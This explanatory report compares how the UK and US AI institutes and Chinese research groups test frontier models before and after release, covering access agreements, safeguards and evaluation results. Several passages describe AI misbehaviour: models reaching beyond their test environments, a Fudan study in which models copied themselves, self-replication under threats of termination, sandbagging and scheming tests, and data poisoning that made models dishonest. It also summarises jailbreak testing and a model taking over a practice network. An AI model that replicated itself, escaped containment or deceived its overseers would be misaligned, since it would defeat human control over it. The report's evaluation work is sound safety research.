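# Testing Frontier AI Models Before and After Release: Chinese Research Groups and the US and UK Institutes

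## What is the difference between testing a model before and after release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba build them in China. The developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, as do a small number of outside organisations, including some government bodies. A developer may agree to give an outside tester access to a model before the public gets it, which is called pre-deployment access. In post-release testing, the tester starts once anyone can use or download the model. Testers can run the same tests in both cases, but the conditions differ a good deal.

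### What the testers measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. To test for network attacks, testers set up a practice network, give the model some tools and a way in, tell it to take over the network, and count how many of the necessary steps it completes.

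The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, built a practice network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute tested several models on it, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and all 32 in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

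The practice network is an easier target than most real ones because nobody defends it and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to their network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Biology is harder to test because nobody can safely let a model help make a pathogen to see whether the help works, so testers use proxies. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes question sets whose answers another AI model grades, sessions in which experts probe the model, and "uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. The institute thought the science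 was too immature for any of these tests to certify a model as safe.

### The stages of a model's life

Developers create a model by training it, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the first phase of training at weeks or months. In a second phase, developers alternate between further training and tests until they are satisfied.

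A model has no natural finishing point, so an outside tester working before release gets a checkpoint, a version saved during development, and the public may get a different one. Test results can differ between checkpoints. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview after its first tests. The newer checkpoint took over the whole practice network in six of ten attempts instead of three, and also completed a second network that the earlier one had failed to complete.

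The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model. Outsiders usually see little of this stage. Some developers then give access to a few chosen partners. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Most people first use a model at the next stage, when the developer opens a chat application or a public API. The API lets paying users send requests to a model running on a provider's servers and get answers without receiving the model's weights.

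In the last stage, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. People often call these open-weight models "open source", although most of their developers don't publish the training data or code. Not every model goes through all five stages. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, while DeepSeek published those of its R1 model. Opening a model in steps, such as to partners, then through an API, then for download, is called staged release.

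"Release" can mean either of the last two stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines model release to cover both. A developer that offers a model through an API can still tighten a filter, close an account, replace the model or withdraw it. Publishing the weights is the only one of the five steps that nobody can undo. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the files down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep it and pass it on, and the developer cannot make them install a safer version.

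A test can come after one release of a model and before another. If a developer opens an API in March and publishes the weights in May, a test result in April comes after API users have gained access but before the weights are available to download.

Irreversibility is also the main argument for testing early, and Chinese and Western experts make it similarly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, whose three leaders come from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers of open-weight models should add tests beyond those they use for closed models, because bad actors can retrain the model and remove its protections.

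### Elicitation and safeguards

A model may get a low score because it lacks the ability being tested or because the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

The computing budget alone can change a test's results. UK AISI measures it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. To compare models over time, the institute caps one set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million on its practice networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Testers can also overstate a model's abilities if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. In its first year, it thought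 it was still far from showing that it could get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could.

Safeguards make elicitation harder. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other safe behaviour that the developer trains into the model. They are part of the weights, but someone who has the weights can often train them away. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that the provider runs around the model on its own servers, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. Many are classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content.

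OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes safeguards both inside and outside the model. At the model level, OpenAI trained Astra to more reliably refuse forbidden requests for help with hacking. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model out of its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors use from outside the model, and gives its monitors more context on users it considers high-risk. A provider can change these outside safeguards without retraining the model. For example, Mythos 5 comes without the safety classifiers that Anthropic puts on Fable 5, the sibling model it sells to the public.

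A tester has to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary user could get from the product, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Government testers often want to measure the latter, and developers often help. OpenAI has described tests in which UK AISI worked with the hacking classifiers disabled to measure the underlying capability. In the US, developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

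### Who does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after launch, and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. It has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre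 has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

Both institutes are government bodies, and neither builds frontier models. They get early access through agreements with developers. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

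China has no single equivalent of the US and UK institutes. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself. Some of its members test models, as do organisations outside it.

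The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the closest of these to the state because it is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is government-backed and builds its own models, the Intern series, as well as testing models. Singer and colleagues reported that the evaluations by CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and a third member ranged from political content, such as output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image, to whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They added that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

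Fudan University in Shanghai is the academic institution among the testers. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a research institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi, who also led the World Internet Conference's report with two others. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and does not build frontier models.

### Who made the model matters too

In general, the British and American institutes get early access to models and test them before release, while Chinese groups test them afterward. But access also depends on who made the model. The British and American institutes negotiate with companies in their own countries, mostly American ones. They have no such arrangement for a new DeepSeek model, so they must start with the version available to the public.

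| Tester | American model behind an API | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Often before release, by agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | After release, through the API or from the downloaded weights |
| Chinese research groups | After release, through the public API | Mostly after release; a laboratory that builds models can test its own earlier |

How much a tester can draw out of a model depends on more than how early they get access. Pre-deployment access can include a version without safeguards, which a public API normally does not offer, but it tends to be brief. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said the team had bet early on automated tests partly because it often had only a short time to learn as much as possible. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no such deadline, can leave out the provider's filters,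 and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. For an open-weight model, someone testing after release may therefore be able to draw out more than a tester who had a week of early access with the safeguards still on.

Testing before release produces results sooner. In its first year, UK AISI estimated that a light round of automated tests, including checks and a report, would take one to two weeks, and that its most thorough work with experts would take several weeks. A group that starts a thorough evaluation on release day therefore cannot finish it until the public has had the model for weeks. But early results may not reach the public any sooner. The developer and the government can read them first, and if the tester has stopped publishing, the public may never see them.

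Timing also affects who can act on the findings. Before release, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch. It can still do much of this after opening an API, but people are already using the model by then. After the weights are released, testers can warn users and governments about a bad result, and the developer may change its next model, but it cannot change the copies that people already have.

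## How do the US and UK institutes get models before release?

The US and UK institutes get unreleased models through voluntary agreements with companies. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model, so the companies have a large say in which models the institutes can access, in what form and for how long.

### The agreements from 2024 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its testing team in November 2023. About a year later, it reported that it had published results for four language models from major companies and carried out several pre-deployment tests. The US institute reached its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

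The two institutes also signed a memorandum of understanding and began testing models together. In late 2024 NIST published accounts of their first joint pre-deployment tests, which covered OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. They do not separate tests before release from tests after it. They also report that the US government refocused the American institute on national security in 2025. Its duties now include looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

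On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements between CAISI and three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, though NIST did not say which terms had changed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

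The agreements cover tests before release, tests after release and joint research. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by then, but NIST did not say how many were done before release. Some involved leading models that were still unreleased in May. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supplied versions with weaker safeguards.

Staff from other parts of the government can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A realistic test of whether a model can help with a weapon or an attack may depend on secret knowledge. UK AISI found that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. A company's own testers may not have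 that information, so the company has a reason to want a government's help.

### A pre-deployment test, step by step

UK AISI's 2026 work on Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because the institute published results for two versions of the model. The institute explains the general method behind such tests in its account of its first year.

The institute first decides which models are worth testing. In its first year it chose models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It judged this partly by how much computation a developer used for training, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss other kinds of dangerous models.

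The developer then provides access. It does not need to send the weights to do this, because it can keep the model on its own servers and give the testers an account. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside testers:

- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, and get only basic documentation.
- With grey-box access, they see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. They may also be able to train it further on their own data, and they get fuller documents on its training and safeguards.
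- With white-box access, they get everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal test results.

Removing safeguards is a separate choice from how much of the model testers can see. A developer can switch off the filters around a model and still let testers see only its answers. OpenAI disabled its hacking classifiers for UK AISI. Anthropic supplied one checkpoint of Mythos Preview and later a newer one.

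UK AISI planned to test models in three tiers. The lightest uses automated tests to cover many subjects quickly. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff move to the second tier, where they tailor their methods to the model, try new ways around its safeguards and read through individual successes and failures. A large jump in ability or a worrying result in the second tier leads to the third, which involves full sessions by outside experts and sometimes experiments on human volunteers. The institute described this plan as an ideal and still a work in progress. It did not yet know how often a light test would miss something that a thorough one would catch.

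Many of the automated tests treat the model as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Testers connect the model to software that gives it tools, passes its commands to a computer and helps it recover from errors. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can score the challenge by checking whether the model found the text. UK AISI runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework that it wrote and released for anyone to use.

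Experts work more slowly and cover less. Sometimes they check whether the model helps with fixed steps in a scenario, such as a particular crime, and sometimes they give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. They usually run each scenario only once, so one lucky or unlucky exchange can affect the finding.

The institute ran Mythos Preview's attempts at the 32-step practice network as an automated test. The number of steps completed means little alone, so the institute considered it alongside other models' scores and its estimate of how long a person would need. It repeated the test when the newer checkpoint arrived.

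The results then go to the developer and the government. UK AISI describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers and gives them feedback, for example on attacks that get past their safeguards. In the US, officials from other agencies may already know the results because they helped run the tests.

The public learns the test results last and in less detail. UK AISI published its results for both checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Developers also tend to summarise outside tests in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its risks, but they write the card themselves. CAISI used to publish its own accounts, as it did for the joint tests in 2024, but has since stopped publishing its research.

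### The American order of June 2026

The US government gets unreleased models through agreements with CAISI. President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it.

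The order gave several departments 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework through which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered;
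- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water.

The 30 days come before the model goes to selected partners, and the public normally gets it later, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. If a developer used all 30 days and then spent another month with partners, the public would get the model about two months after the government first did.

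The May draft had allowed a window of up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington consultancy BGR. The order also keeps a more important concession to developers by ruling out the use of this section to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order is a mixed result for CAISI. A month after NIST called CAISI the industry's main point of contact, the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency in charge of the new framework. It gave the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, only a consulting role, and did not mention CAISI. The order also covers less than CAISI's agreements, because only a model's hacking ability determines whether it is covered. A model that was unusually helpful to someone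 making a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

By August, the NSA had a leading role in the voluntary testing and wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were participating.

The framework is secret. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders know that developers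 can offer the government up to 30 days, but not how many have done so, which tests the government runs or what it does about a bad result.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

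- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- a committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

None of the four obliges a company to give CAISI a model before release. The accord adds an outside check on the company's own controls. A tester with only the model can find out what it can do, but learns little about whether the developer would notice if it misbehaved during training. By September that gap was hard to ignore, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord asks companies to make sure their models do not hack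 or enter systems in unintended ways.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms similarly. In early December the government and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still described the accord as nonbinding. The companies will choose their own outside auditors. They are to hire them by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

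The accord and the CAISI agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers whose agreements NIST had announced by May.

### The British basis

UK AISI depends on its relationships with developers for early access to models, because it is not a regulator and has no statutory power to demand them. It also has no equivalent of the American order to rely on.

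International declarations give pre-release testing political support but give the institutes no right of access to models. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments agreed that evaluations should be a key part of how they govern AI. At the Seoul summit the following year, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a role in setting thresholds, meaning levels of risk or ability that should trigger action. UK AISI has used this to justify its work on thresholds, but ignoring a threshold does not break British law.

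The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to give independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, that access includes versions without safeguards. But Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means.

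### What a developer risks by giving access

Companies have reasons to be careful about what they share. A frontier model is among a developer's most valuable assets, so theft of the weights is a danger. Details of its training could help a competitor build something similar. Test results are sensitive too, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it.

Hurel and colleagues match each kind of access to the risks it brings. They rate a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if it helps only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for five of the risks.

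| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Working out how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Model internals, reading only | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with changes allowed | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
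| Settings and hidden instructions | Not rated | Not rated | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and connected software | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Even the most limited access, which only allows sending requests to a model, carries some risk. Someone with this access cannot copy the weights directly, but can collect a huge number of answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues still place this kind of access among the least risky overall. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because someone could plant a hidden behaviour that stays in the model and affects later users.

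They also rate stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a test has ended, as high risks when a tester has access to the computers that run a model. These problems have little to do with AI, but either can turn a limited arrangement into a serious breach.

Most of the proposed remedies are familiar from other security work. A developer can let testers work with the weights inside an environment that nothing can leave, and set testers' accounts to expire automatically. Contracts can require testers to destroy data afterwards and to report any dangerous ability to the developer within a fixed number of hours. In return, a developer can promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith.

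The ratings deserve some caution because they come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and the paper calls them indicative. Google, which decides how much access to give outsiders, supported the project. The paper covers private companies and independent researchers who test closed models, and excludes government regulators. The technical risks should be similar for UK AISI or CAISI, but a government can offer protections that a small testing company can't, such as classified facilities.

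There is also little evidence that outside testers cause leaks. Most of the incidents in the paper are unrelated to evaluations. In the closest case, Meta gave approved researchers the files for its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and gives testers an account avoids that particular danger.

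### The developer decides what to share

The main weakness of the arrangement is that developers set the terms for testing their own models. They choose whether to offer a model, which checkpoint to provide, whether to remove the safeguards, how much to reveal about the training and how long testers have. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found wide differences between companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Testers and developers still have not agreed on a minimum level of access.

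A company's choice of which checkpoint to share can greatly affect test results. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that UK AISI received took over the practice network in three of ten attempts, while a newer one did so in six. Anthropic supplied both, and nothing suggests that it held back the first time, since the model was still changing. But a less cooperative company could share only the weaker checkpoint, and the testers might have no way of knowing.

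Limited access can also mislead testers about the version they do have. Stephen Casper and colleagues, cited by Hurel and colleagues, argue that testers who see only a model's answers can misjudge why it behaves as it does. These testers can try only a limited number of requests, and their choice of requests affects the result.

The institutes argue that they can do more by cooperating with developers than they could otherwise. NIST cites its access to versions of models with safeguards removed, and says the agreements lead developers to improve their products voluntarily. UK AISI argues that an outside tester is useful even without formal powers, because it chooses which risks to examine, has no commercial stake in the result and can draw on government knowledge of security threats. UK AISI does not certify models as safe, so a developer cannot fairly present a good result as official approval.

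These are good reasons to prefer voluntary tests to none, but a tester can examine a model independently and still depend on the developer to supply the right one. UK AISI partly addresses this by also testing models after release, when it can compare the model it received with the one the public got. That works only for models that reach the public. If a company uses a powerful model internally and never offers it to a tester, neither institute can insist on seeing it.

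## How do Chinese research groups get the models they test?

Chinese research groups usually test a model after its release. They download the weights if the developer has published them, and otherwise send requests through an API. Neither route requires an agreement with the developer, so the groups can choose which models to test and when to start. But they can test only the public version, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China.

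### The models in the Shanghai reports

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, seven with open weights and six proprietary, for version 1.5 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The team chose from models available before its evaluation period ended on 31 January 2026.

| Developer | Open weights | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-max |
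| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | Doubao-seed-1-8 |
| Google | Gemma-3-27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.1 | |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.7 | |
| Anthropic | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | | GPT-5.2 |
| xAI | | Grok-4 |

Chinese companies made eight of the 13 models and American companies made five. Most of the Chinese models have open weights and most of the American ones don't. However, Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models, and Alibaba lets anyone download a model with 235 billion parameters but keeps its flagship, which has more than a trillion, on its own servers. A Chinese tester who wants to study Alibaba's best model therefore depends on Alibaba for access, much as a tester of GPT-5.2 depends on OpenAI.

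The laboratory lists each model's developer, size and type, and whether it is open-source or proprietary, but doesn't say how it accessed the proprietary models. This omission hardly matters for Qwen3-max and Doubao, because Alibaba and ByteDance sell access to them inside China, but it matters more for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing how the laboratory accessed a model, readers can't tell which settings and filters applied during testing.

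The laboratory left its own Intern models off the list, as it had in the first report. The reports therefore test only other organisations' models and don't show how the laboratory's own models compare.

### How the 2025 and 2026 reports differ

The laboratory published version 1.0, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in July 2025. It covers seven areas of risk:

- cyber offence, meaning the ability to help a human hacker or carry out an attack alone;
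- biological and chemical risks, such as hazardous knowledge and the ability to find mistakes in a laboratory procedure;
- persuasion and manipulation, measured by how far a model shifts the opinions of people or of other models;
- strategic deception and scheming, which includes "sandbagging", or doing badly on a test on purpose;
- uncontrolled AI research and development, in which a model seems to follow its developers' goals but secretly works towards another;
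- self-replication, in which a model copies its weights and software to another machine and gets the copy running;
- collusion, in which several AI agents work together to commit fraud.

The laboratory then sorted its results into three zones. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a more controlled release. The developer of a model in the red zone should suspend development, deployment or both.

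None of the 18 models in version 1.0 reached the red zone. All of them were in the green zone for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion. The laboratory was least sure about biology and chemistry, where it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

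Version 1.5 updates only five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical risks. This gap is significant because biology and chemistry were the areas of the first report that most needed a follow-up.

Version 1.0 tested 13 open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and the French company Mistral, and five proprietary ones, all American. None of the 18 appears in version 1.5. (Its section on model selection still lists Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral among the families it covers, apparently because that text was left over from the older report.) The smallest model in version 1.0 had 7 billion parameters, and the smallest in version 1.5 has 27 billion. Readers can compare the field in July 2025 with the field in early 2026, but they can't follow any one model from one report to the next.

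The laboratory chose models for variety, so neither list is a list of the strongest models available. It wanted large and small models, open and closed ones, successive versions of the same family, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Version 1.0 included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the larger Opus 4, and OpenAI's o4-mini but not o3, although all four were on the market before the cutoff of 10 July 2025. Choosing for variety is a sensible way to study what makes models risky, but it weakens the headline result. "No model crossed a red line" applies only to the 18 models on the list, and some stronger ones were publicly available.

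In version 1.5, Liu and colleagues also made several of the tests harder. To measure how much a model could help a human hacker, they used capture-the-flag challenges from CyBench, a public set. To see whether a model could attack by itself, they expanded their own test, PACEbench, to 32 practice environments. The models solved easy and medium capture-the-flag challenges quickly but failed those that required long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at changing course after an error. This finding was out of date within two months of the report, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack.

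The laboratory added a scenario to its self-replication test in which the model has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. For AI research, it studied how agents change as they build up their own memories and tools. It also watched agents built with the OpenClaw software interact on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the interaction did not seem to make them less safe.

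In one of the new experiments on deception, the laboratory trained models on data that included some bad examples, and found that a share of 1–5% was enough to make the models dishonest on unrelated subjects. This experiment required training the models, not just sending them requests. Testers can train a model whose weights they have downloaded, but they can train a proprietary model only if the provider sells a training service.

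The laboratory's project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, listed version 1.5 as the current one in April 2026.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise, tests models on a regular schedule. The first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform follows models from 15 developers in China and abroad, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control (AI systems acting outside human control).

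Concordia AI mostly uses benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, that other researchers have published. Some measure capability. In one biology benchmark, a model has to find the errors in a laboratory procedure, and in another it has to interpret DNA and protein sequences. Other benchmarks measure safety, for example by counting how often a model refuses harmful requests about biology. Safety is harder to define for loss of control, so Concordia AI uses a test of honesty, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or actions.

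Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each area, and the platform combines the two into a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls with safety. A very capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can therefore have a lower Risk Index than a weaker model that answers them. In the 2025 report, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Index scores in all four areas, even though they were among the most capable.

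The report also tracked the highest Risk Index that any model had reached so far. Over the year to autumn 2025, this record rose in every area:

| Risk area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures describe the riskiest model in each area, and the average model may have changed much less. Trends also differed by company. Scores for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. Scores rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology.

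The separate scores are more informative than the index. The best CyBench score rose from 25 to 40 in a year, and four models did better than human experts at finding errors in biology procedures. Refusals had not increased to match these capabilities. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused less than 20%. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, so most of the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety scores were reasoning models.

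Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with 17–50% the year before. The two increases may not be comparable, because Concordia AI may have changed how it calculates the index in the new version.

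A single index can hide the reason for a change. It can go up because a model got better at biology or because the model started refusing less, and these changes call for different responses. The safety score is also hard to compare between open and closed models, since a provider's filters can raise the score of a model behind an API.

### Two narrower projects

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, thinks researchers rely too much on existing benchmarks. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForesightSafety Bench* that these benchmarks concentrate on known dangers and recycle old data. They criticize earlier work in general on these grounds, including the Shanghai laboratory's first report.

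Their own benchmark has 94 risk categories in three tiers. The first covers basic safety, such as privacy, hate speech and whether a person can interrupt the model. The second covers newer dangers, such as AI in robots, AI in scientific research, and catastrophic risks. The third covers eight fields of use, including medicine, finance and law. The benchmark is much broader than the dangerous-capability evaluations that the British and American institutes run, and most of it concerns ordinary harms.

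The institute tested 22 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen models. It ran the tests with plain requests and again with five kinds of jailbreak. The Claude models were the safest overall, and the DeepSeek and GPT models matched them or came close. The Llama models did well on plain requests for basic harmful content, but far more of these requests succeeded with jailbreaks. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe on several measures than the ordinary version.

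Tong and colleagues take that last result as evidence that extra reasoning ability can reduce safety. That is plausible, but it is based on one pair of models, and DeepSeek may have changed other things between the two. The tested models include some with public weights, such as Llama, and others that outsiders can use only through a provider, such as Claude.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University studied the much narrower question of whether two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer and told it to replicate. An attempt counted as a success if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. Llama succeeded in half of its attempts and Qwen in 90%.

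These models had been told to copy themselves, so the result shows that they could but is little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted. The study also required downloadable weights, because a model can copy itself only if it can access its own files, and a proprietary model's weights stay on the provider's servers. OpenAI and Google had both rated the self-replication risk of their own models as low, but the Fudan group could not check those ratings by running the same experiment on those models.

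### When a developer hires the tester

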